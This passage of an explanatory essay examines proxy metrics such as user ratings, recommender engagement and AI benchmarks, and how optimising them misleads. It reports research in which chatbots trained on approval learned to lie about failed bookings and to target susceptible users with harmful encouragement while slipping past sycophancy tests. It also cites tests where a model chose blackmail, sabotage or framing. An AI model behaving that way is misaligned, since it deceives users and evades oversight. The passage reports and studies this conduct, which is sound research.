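| The user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user had acted on a judgement taken from Claude | Much lower |
| The user had taken an action that didn't fit their values | Much lower |

Users in the last two groups often expressed regret. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote "it wasn't me". Those who had adopted a false belief mostly still held it, so they saw no reason to complain. A lab can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise before they rate, but the ratings reward harm that users mistake for help.

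These data can't show that the risky replies caused the approval. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues add that some users may consistently want to defer to an adviser, in which case their approval wouldn't be a mistake.

Anthropic's own reward model was less likely than its users to favour disempowering replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to elicit such replies, generated 32 answers to each, and kept those that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. Selecting more strictly for high scores did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers, even though the reward model had learned to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. A lab that wanted to remove disempowering answers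 would need another signal.

### An early experiment on targeting susceptible users

Before any of these studies, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what training on approval might do in the worst case. The researchers used small open models and simulated users because they thought deploying such chatbots to real people would be costly and possibly unethical. A second model played the user and gave feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

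In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the simulated user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to provide it.

The most important result came when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose the ratings run from 0 to 1:

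| Reply | Average rating from most users (98%) | Average rating from susceptible users (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Encouragement | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Giving everyone sensible advice scores an average of 0.788, and encouraging everyone scores 0.116. Encouraging only the susceptible users scores highest, at 0.802. An A/B test would record the 0.014 gain over sensible advice for everyone as a small improvement, even though every susceptible user now gets harmful advice.

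Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change, because their prompts didn't contain the cues that set it off. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect. Using another model to remove harmful conversations helped more. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but led it to talk users out of travelling instead.

Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable. In the main version of their experiment, the descriptions of susceptible users also implied that they were gullible, though the result held without this. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can lead a model to target susceptible users, but not that this happened in ChatGPT. HH flattered users so indiscriminately that they noticed within hours or days, whereas a model that flattered only those who welcomed it would have drawn fewer complaints.

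### How close is the parallel with recommenders?

Han and colleagues say they drew on recommender research when they trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions.

| Point of comparison | Recommenders | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Free data on behaviour | Clicks, watch time, reactions | Thumbs, hearts, choices between two answers |
| Short tests | One or two weeks of launch metrics | Small A/B tests of ratings and return visits |
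| Doubts that lost to numbers | Stepanov's proposal on reshares at Facebook | Model Behavior's objection to HH |
| What the proxy selects | Posts that already exist | The wording of a new answer |
| Correction | Change a weight | Train a new model or restore an old one |
| Published standard | Mainly rules about what people may post | Statements of how the model should behave |

At Facebook, Stepanov's team could point to early tests in which false content spread more slowly, but Zuckerberg gave priority to another measured outcome. Facebook needed a different rule for weighing the results it had. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, by contrast, had only its impression of HH, and reviewers ignored its warning about a problem they couldn't measure. A test for sycophancy might have changed their decision.

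Because a chatbot writes its own content, the harm it can do isn't limited by what people have already written. A recommender can only show praise for a café that sells soggy cereal if somebody has written that praise. ChatGPT can write it on demand for any idea and tailor it to the person asking. A change in training can also affect every subject at once, while Facebook could change the ranking of political posts alone. Labs do have some selective tools. For example, OpenAI now sends some conversations with people in distress to models it considers safer.

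### Where the comparison misleads

The visibility of the flaws explains better than engineering does why OpenAI acted faster than Facebook. Engineers can edit a recommender's weight in a day, and Facebook could have removed the points for angry reactions at any time, but it took more than a year to act on its data scientists' findings. OpenAI replaced HH about four days after finishing its release. Retraining can also be quick, since each of Meta's training runs took one or two days on 256 processors. Facebook's users couldn't see the weight of an emoji, while anyone could post a screenshot of ChatGPT's flattery. GG's flattery was less conspicuous, and OpenAI was much slower to deal with it.

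Approval and time spent can move in opposite directions, so the usual claim that chatbots are repeating social media's mistake of maximising engagement is also only partly right. Meta's heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations, while HH tended to prolong them too much. A thumbs-up is a judgement that the user chooses to express, so its closest counterpart at YouTube is the star rating in a survey, not watch time.

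Star ratings didn't help YouTube with flat-earth videos because those videos can satisfy the people who watch them. OpenAI had the same problem with chatbot answers that users liked. Asking people for their opinion helps when they can tell that something has wasted their time, but it helps much less when the content has misled them. A chatbot that gives advice has many more chances to mislead people than a feed of cookery videos does.

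An A/B test of a new ranking formula misses how creators adapt to it, but a test of a new chatbot includes its new answers, so in principle OpenAI could have found HH's flattery by reading what it wrote to the test group. A short test of a chatbot can still miss how people change over months, for instance by confiding in it more. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

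Published standards also make less difference than one might expect. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and an expert quoted in Fortune before the rollback noted that HH plainly violated it. Outsiders could therefore judge the release against the company's own words, which is harder with a feed whose owner promises "meaningful" interactions. But the Model Spec didn't stop the release, because none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured whether a model followed that part of it. YouTube's limit on borderline videos is cruder than a written account of good behaviour, but it includes a number that staff can check.

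## Why do shared benchmarks outlast their known flaws?

OpenAI could have added a test for sycophancy without asking anyone, but a shared benchmark is harder to change. It is a standard set of tasks and scoring rules that people use mainly to compare systems. A score of 70% means little until other labs report theirs, so anyone who drops a flawed benchmark alone can no longer make that comparison, even if everyone else knows about the flaw.

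Suppose two research groups each choose between an old test and a better new one. A group gets 1 point of value from what the old test tells it about its own system, or 2 points from the new test. It gets 3 more points if the other group uses the same test. These are group A's payoffs:

| | Group B uses the old test | Group B uses the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Group A uses the old test | 4 | 1 |
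| Group A uses the new test | 2 | 5 |

If both groups use the old test, group A would fall from 4 points to 2 by switching alone. If both switched, both would be better off and neither would want to go back. With many groups, let s be the share of the others that have switched, and suppose that comparisons become more valuable as more groups take part. A group then gets 2 + 3s points from the new test and 1 + 3(1 − s) from the old one, so it gains by switching once more than a third of the others have switched.

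A group could also report both tests. It would get 5 points minus a deduction for the extra work, which beats 4 whenever the deduction is below 1. The game therefore explains persistence best when a second test takes a lot of work. In machine translation a second test takes almost no work, and researchers still kept to the old one.

### Machine translation and BLEU

BLEU, introduced in 2002, scores a translation by how many of its words and short phrases also appear in a human reference translation, with a deduction if the output is too short. If the reference is "The doctor arrived late", the correct translation "The physician got there late" shares two of its five words with the reference and no two-word phrase. The wrong translation "The doctor arrived early" scores higher because it shares three of its four words and two of its three two-word phrases. Researchers calculate BLEU over a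 whole test set, which evens out some of these errors.

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them. In 74.3%, it was the only metric and there was no human evaluation, and in 2019 and 2020 that share reached 82.1%. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, which their studies had shown to agree better with human judgement. But 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the main conferences, apart from the papers that proposed them.

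The choice of metric could change the winner. In a 2020 contest to translate Japanese news into English, the NiuTrans system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than one from Tohoku University and its partners. Most papers would have treated that gap as clear evidence of a better system. But the Tohoku system scored very slightly higher on chrF, a newer metric that compares sequences of characters, and human judges also put it ahead.

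Marie and colleagues assume that researchers stayed with BLEU because they wanted their results to be comparable with earlier work and felt they knew what a one-point difference meant. Reviewers also enforced the habit. One wrote of being "rather suspicious" that a paper reported another metric but not BLEU.

Researchers gave up a better measure to keep scores comparable across papers, but many of those scores were not comparable. In nearly 40% of papers from 2019 and 2020, researchers compared their own scores with scores copied from other papers, often without checking that both had been computed the same way. Marie and colleagues took the Tohoku system's output and changed only how the text was split into words and punctuation before scoring. Its BLEU score rose from 25.5 to 27.8, an increase about twice the original gap between Tohoku and NiuTrans.

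The simple game can't explain why so few researchers reported a second metric, since they could compute chrF with little extra work on the output they already had. Readers may learn little from an unfamiliar metric until other papers use it. A researcher whose system wins on BLEU may also not want to look for a metric on which it loses.

Researchers have since moved much of their evaluation to learned metrics such as COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. WMT, the yearly conference that ran the 2020 contest, helped by collecting human ratings of many systems on the same texts, so anyone could see which metrics matched human judgment. It also gave researchers a common signal to switch when the organisers of its 2022 comparison of metrics advised them to stop using BLEU. Many papers still report BLEU scores beside the newer ones, as we would expect from the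 game when reporting both takes little extra work.

Academic research on recommenders has a similar problem. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) cites a review of studies about evaluation, 32% of which used a single metric. Many still included prediction-error measures that the field agrees are inadequate for judging how well a system serves users. Reviewers have also objected to human-focused work by Said and his co-authors because it showed no improvement in an algorithm.

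### Why guessing pays on most AI benchmarks

Hallucinations are plausible false statements by a language model, such as an invented date of birth. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations persist partly because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this scoring, guessing can never lower a model's score. A model with a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know".

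A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" still scores 0, a model that is right with probability p expects

p − L × (1 − p)

from answering. That is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 and should abstain, while at 90% it expects 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 and should answer.

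Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses an AI grader to score chat replies out of ten. But its grading instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a bluff may still score higher than "I don't know".

Results from two OpenAI models show how much the scoring rule matters. The first three rows are from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) and give results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The other rows are calculated from those results using the formula.

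| | GPT-5 thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older model is two points more accurate, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model doesn't seem to have less knowledge. The researchers repeated the comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*. The newer model again had lower accuracy, 16.0% to 20.6%, but with an instruction never to abstain, it was slightly ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%.

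OpenAI released the more cautious model anyway, so accuracy scores don't determine what a lab does. But they make caution look like a step backwards, which gives a lab that wants to advertise progress a reason to avoid it.

### Would a penalty fix it?

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state how wrong answers and abstentions are scored, so that the model can decide when to guess. They want this change made to the main benchmarks because a separate hallucination test has little influence while dozens of other tests reward guessing.

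The *Nature* version tests whether such scoring would encourage labs to adopt a fix for hallucination. The fix has a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers conflict. The table shows average scores on 4,326 SimpleQA questions before and after the fix.

| Model | Accuracy | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
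| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The fix lowers every model's accuracy but raises every penalised score. It raised all four scores even when the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, so the penalty alone is enough to make the fix look worthwhile. Stating the penalty still helps, because labs then don't have to agree on one correct penalty and a benchmark can vary it to see whether a model adjusts.

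The four models abstained more often as the stated stakes rose, but not often enough. Without the fix, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Because the wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did, a leaderboard that treated frequent abstention as a sign of honesty would create another flawed proxy, and a lab could raise its score by adding one sentence to the prompt.

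The revised paper also concedes that real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. A model might learn to be careful only when a question comes with a scoring rule. A benchmark could instead apply unannounced penalties suited to each question, but somebody would have to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Fixing shared benchmarks also takes coordination, because the remedy needs the whole industry to change its metrics, as Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* notes. The examples of adoption so far are additional scores and new tests. In 2026, Anthropic reported a "net score" for its models that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that answer questions from a company's documents, deducts 4 points for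 each error, which raises that threshold to 80%. It doesn't tell the systems about the rule, because it measures how the products behave as sold. Both scores discourage bluffing, but Kalai and colleagues had argued that side measures like these would not be enough.

### Leaderboards based on votes

LM Arena has no answer key because visitors vote between two models' replies, so it avoids the problem of right-or-wrong grading. Its operators rank the models from these votes with the same Bradley–Terry formula that labs use for reward models.

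*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each measured score had a random error of about 10 points, we would expect the highest score to be about 20 points too high. In practice some versions are better than others, so only part of the gain from picking the highest score is luck.

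Large companies also got more data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all test prompts and OpenAI's received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can train on these prompts and votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain could be real improvement, since the prompts come from actual users. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a separate critique, warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

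*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, has many authors from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Cohere began the study after one of its models seemed to appear too rarely. LM Arena's operators had promised in December 2024 to show models at consistent rates, but Singh and colleagues reported that differences continued. They asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time. The operators publicly rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that any developer could submit more models. This argument answers the complaint about access better than the one about selective publication, because publishing only the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every developer may do it.

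LM Arena's operators could change the rules for every company at once, which nobody could do for BLEU. But a ranking without the best-known models would attract few visitors, so the operators have a reason to keep the largest companies happy. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the problems built up gradually, through concessions to large developers. The criticism didn't end the leaderboard's influence. Seven months later, Altman still wanted OpenAI to top it.

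### How a coding benchmark lost its main sponsor

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software by running hidden tests on its fixes. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Labs soon made it a standard part of their model releases.

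In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other labs to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that staff reviewed the benchmark because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and they wanted to know whether the models or the test was at fault. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems. One problem's tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned.

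That makes about 82 defective problems out of 500. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to it. Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details recalled from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the field's progress in the previous six months. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the official solutions.

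The coordination game helps explain why OpenAI could leave. Once the best models all score just below a test's ceiling, comparing their scores is of little use. If the value of comparison in the example falls from 3 points to 0.5, staying with the old test is worth 1.5 and being the only one to leave is worth 2. BLEU never reached this point because scores always had room to rise. The winning Japanese system in 2020 scored only 26.6 out of 100.

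OpenAI also named a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which it called imperfect but less contaminated. It paid for an audit that could benefit all its competitors. A single lab has little reason to do such work while the old scores still make its models look good.

The research group Epoch AI still lists the old benchmark, though its page *SWE-bench Verified* marks it "Flawed". Epoch upgraded its software for running the test in the same month that OpenAI gave the test up.

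## Which measurements can stand in for a better target?

OpenAI could urge other labs to drop SWE-bench Verified partly because it had another test to recommend. A company that wants to rely less on clicks or thumbs-up ratings also needs a substitute. A ranking formula needs a number for every post, and a launch review needs a number within a week or two. The number also has to stay informative once engineers or creators start trying to raise it, or a model is trained to raise it.

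Few measures of what people value meet all three conditions, so most substitutes are only better proxies. A simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) illustrates the value of a better proxy. The designers of a feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The feed's total value is the sum of its scores on these four goals, but attention is limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The best feed scores 5 on each goal, for a total of 20.

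Suppose the feed starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement quality, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, a total of 16. If engineers optimise only revenue and engagement quality, the total can rise to 20 at first, but it ends at 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero. If they also find a way to measure diversity and optimise it too, the total ends at 17.3. That is higher than at the start, but well-being still falls to zero and the company would do better to stop optimising early.

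### When the better label is already in the records

Health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. It ranked patients by the expected cost of their care, as a proxy for how much care they needed. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely to get a place than white patients with the same level of need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients have better access to care, so they tend to seek more treatment and cost more than equally sick Black patients.

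Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One can easily see a doctor and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other has a harder time seeing one and will cost $7,000. If the cutoff is $10,000, even a perfect forecast of costs gives a place only to the first patient. The real algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, so checking the accuracy of its cost predictions would not have exposed the problem.

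The remedy was to predict something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions, which requires no survey or long wait. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues' corrected algorithm was much fairer and more accurate, though they had studied only one algorithm at one medical centre. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* gives their estimate that the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help could have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate is best read as the effect of removing the whole disparity, and a new label may remove only part of it.

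A count of diagnosed illnesses is still a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so unequal access to care can distort this count too, though probably less than it distorts spending.

### Predicting slow outcomes from quick ones

A platform can't wait six months to find out whether each change keeps people coming back. It can instead use surrogates, which are quickly measured quantities that predict the slow outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them into one prediction:

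Surrogate index = expected long-run outcome, given a person's early results and background

The company estimates this relationship from past records, which needn't include any experiment. It then runs a short A/B test and calculates

Estimated long-run effect = average index in the test group − average index in the control group

In the simplest case, this means multiplying the test's effect on each surrogate by its weight in the past records and adding the results. Suppose that in past data each extra click in the first two weeks was associated with 0.01 more active days over the next six months, and each extra visit with 0.5 more. A new ranking formula raises clicks by 3 per user and lowers visits by 0.2. The index predicts a change of 0.01 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.07 active days per user. Reviewers using the index would therefore reject the formula, although they would have released it based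 on clicks alone.

The method assumes that the change affects the long-run outcome only through the surrogates. If the new formula also makes people trust the platform less, but they don't act on that distrust for three months, two weeks of clicks and visits will miss the loss. The method also assumes that the relationship between the surrogates and the outcome stays the same under the new change. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that has learned from informative adverts that clicks lead to purchases. If it then tests a clickbait advert, clicks rise and the index wrongly predicts more sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate would reduce the error.

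Past records can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both short-term behavior and long-term outcomes. People with a lot of free time click more and return more, so a company may attribute return visits to clicks when they are due to free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden causes make the surrogate index overestimate long-run effects. In the worst case, short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

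Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey's team set this result aside, built the index from records in three other places, and tried to estimate the result from early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments.

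| Months of early data | Estimate if the early effect simply continues | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 36 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With 18 months of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, while the simple estimate was nearly twice as high. But with only three months of data, the index was much too low, and researchers could not have told from those data how much more they needed. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have already matched long-run results in several studies.

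### Do surrogates work on platforms?

The simplest surrogate is an early reading of the same metric, such as two weeks of viewing used to predict two months. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested such surrogates at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. Conclusions based on 14 days of data agreed with the 63-day results about 95% of the time, but the surrogates identified as few as 65% of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified releasing. Both figures can be true if few changes are worth releasing. If 10 in 100 are, a surrogate that misses three or four of them and gets everything else right still agrees with the long test at least 96% of the time.

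*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that more elaborate surrogates often do no better than an early reading of the same metric. They also thought that effects rarely change direction over time, and that published work exaggerates how often this happens because reversals are interesting. The reversals at Facebook and YouTube described earlier are therefore unusual. But the experts named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, and those are the changes a company would make to rely less on engagement.

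Even when a short test gets the direction of an effect right, it can understate the size. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily active users. If the effect grows smoothly towards its final level, only about 28% of it has appeared by day 14. Detecting an effect that small takes about 13 times as many users as detecting the full one.

A surrogate can also stop working once teams try to raise it. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without raising day-60 activity much. A surrogate learned from experiments on notifications may also fail for experiments on ranking.

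Past experiments are a better basis for a surrogate than ordinary usage records, but they can also mislead. Random assignment sometimes puts more of the keen users in one group, which then has both more clicks and more return visits. Across many experiments, this chance variation makes clicks appear to cause return visits even if none of the tested changes had any effect. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half and measuring clicks in one half and return visits in the other.

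Learning a surrogate from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the surrogate has components, and many companies have too few. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing fully replaces a well-run long experiment. But even a few long experiments can show whether a surrogate leads to the right decisions.

A surrogate index is also only as good as the slow outcome it predicts. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, an index matched the effect on 18-month revenue, while policies tuned to revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. That is an improvement for a company that wants revenue, but an index that predicts active days still rewards compulsive use. The same mathematics would work for predicting whether people say a year later that the service was good for them, but a company would first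 have to collect such answers.

### How Google learned to show fewer adverts

Google used long experiments to build a short-term predictor for its search adverts. Showing more adverts earns more money at first, but people may learn to ignore them. Suppose extra adverts raise revenue by 5% in a two-week test and users later become 8% less likely to click. Revenue would end up at 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its old level, a loss of 3.4%.

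The difficulty was to separate what users had learned from the immediate effect of seeing more adverts. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe their solution:

1. Show one group a changed set of adverts for about three months, and another group the usual ones.
2. Then show both groups the same adverts.
3. Attribute any remaining difference in how often they click to what they saw before.

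This gives an answer only after the experiment ends. To track the learning during the experiment, Google also showed the changed adverts to a new random group each day. Each new group saw the same adverts that day as the long-term group but had almost no history with them, so the difference between the two groups measured the learning so far.

The main cause of the slow effect was the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measured this by the advert's relevance and the quality of the page it linked to. Both can be measured in a short test, so Google could use them to predict the slow effect and judge new changes by that prediction. In 2011 it changed the auction that ranks adverts to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over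 two years, and reported benefits for both users and the business.

This is a strong case because the predictor changed decisions that affected income. But each three-month study gave the model only one data point, and Google found it much harder to predict the effects of changing the page's layout than of changing the adverts. Three months may also be too short for other services. Sigerson and colleagues note that at the music service Pandora, the effects of more adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

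Other platforms may have less to gain from showing fewer adverts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had Facebook users install a browser extension that hid 82% of adverts, and the time they spent on the platform rose by only 6%. The 6% figure measures time, not willingness to click on adverts, so it doesn't contradict Google's result, but it suggests that Facebook couldn't count on much extra use to make up for the lost adverts.

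Google's predictor helped users because annoying them eventually cost the company money. It would not have detected a harm that left people just as willing to click.

### Asking people whether they would come back

YouTube's star ratings record what people thought of a video they have watched. In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta instead asked users of a large video feed how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just been shown. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared them with answers to two other questions: whether a video matched the person's interests and whether it was worth their time.

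A model that used past behaviour but no survey answers correctly predicted whether someone would return the next day in 78% of cases. Adding the answer to the new question raised this to 83%. Neither of the other questions improved accuracy significantly. For people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%.

The validation has some weaknesses. Only eight people were interviewed to check whether users understood the question. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.63 between the new question and "worth your time", with a confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.75. The interval should contain the estimate, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

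To rank posts that nobody has rated, Meta trained a second model to predict the answers. It adjusts a post's score as follows, where p is the predicted chance that the user would say they were likely to return:

- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract a penalty proportional to 0.38 − p.
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that the bonus is 0.05 and the penalty rate is 0.5. A post with p = 0.8 then gains 0.05, and one with p = 0.2 loses 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. Making no adjustment to posts between the two thresholds limits the damage from poor predictions, which matters because Meta chose a lower threshold that is right only 60% of the time.

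These are the main results of a 14-day A/B test:

| Metric | Change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The gain in sessions is tiny, equal to one extra session in almost three years for someone who opened the app 100 times a month. The drops in reports and "not interested" feedback are much larger and suggest that people saw fewer posts they disliked. But the prediction model's inputs included signs of negative feedback, so part of these drops may come from those signs and not from the survey. Meta could have checked by running the same adjustment with a model trained without survey answers.

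The change passed the ordinary launch test because it improved engagement and reduced complaints. That result would help a company whose executives must approve a survey-based signal. But a survey about returning is a closer proxy for retention than for what users value. People who can't stop watching a feed may truthfully say they are very likely to come back. The paper's wording became more careful on this point. The 2025 version faulted clicks for failing to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention", while Bakhshi and colleagues' later version refers only to whether a recommendation supports future return.

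### Showing more variety without measuring value

A platform may be able to serve users better without measuring value at all. In the model of niche items by Besbes and colleagues, a policy that first offers everyone one popular and one niche item greatly raises users' total value at little cost to a patient platform. Their formulas make it possible to see why. Suppose 1% of users love niche items, which are worth 99 to them and −1 to everyone else, while popular items are worth 1 to everybody. Random variation in taste means that people don't always pick the item they usually prefer. These are the results for a single visit:

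| | Two popular items | One popular, one niche |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an ordinary user picks something | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Value to an ordinary user | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Value to a niche lover | 1.86 | 99 |
| Average value over all users | 1.86 | 2.38 |

Ordinary users lose a little on that visit, but the platform quickly identifies them. Only 9% of them pick the niche item, whereas niche lovers almost always do, so anyone who doesn't pick it is almost certainly an ordinary user. The platform shows those users two popular items from then on. An ordinary user therefore sees a niche item on about 1.1 visits on average, which hardly matters over the hundreds of visits the platform expects.

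The size of the gain depends on how much the minority values niche items, which a platform can't learn from clicks. If niche items were worth 10 to these users instead of 99, their choices would look almost the same, but the long-run gain in average value would fall from about 52% to about 4%. A platform that adopts this policy is relying on an untested belief about how much these users value niche items.

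Field results are mixed. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that when Pinterest made its recommendations more diverse in past experiments, clicks and saves fell by more than 1%. When YouTube diversified its home page, more people watched at least one video a day, and Sigerson and colleagues cite the finding that this effect grew over more than four months. Both companies measured use rather than value, so neither result tests the model's central claim. Together they suggest that a company should judge variety over months rather than by two weeks of clicks.

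With this method, the platform still learns from clicks as a proxy and still needs a rule for accepting the initial loss, but users depend less on the proxy being right about every item.

### AI graders and written principles

An AI grader can score every answer within seconds, so it meets the coverage and speed requirements. Strong models can also closely match experts' judgements, but Mahmoud and colleagues showed in their rubric experiments that accurate grading doesn't make up for incomplete criteria.

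People write principles to try to state the target itself. Anthropic's experiments with its constitution give some evidence on whether training on principles changes more than a test score. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations that gave them an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did so 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples and measured the size of each set in tokens, or fragments of words.

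| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping responses where an AI judge confirmed that the model resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those reasoned responses | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

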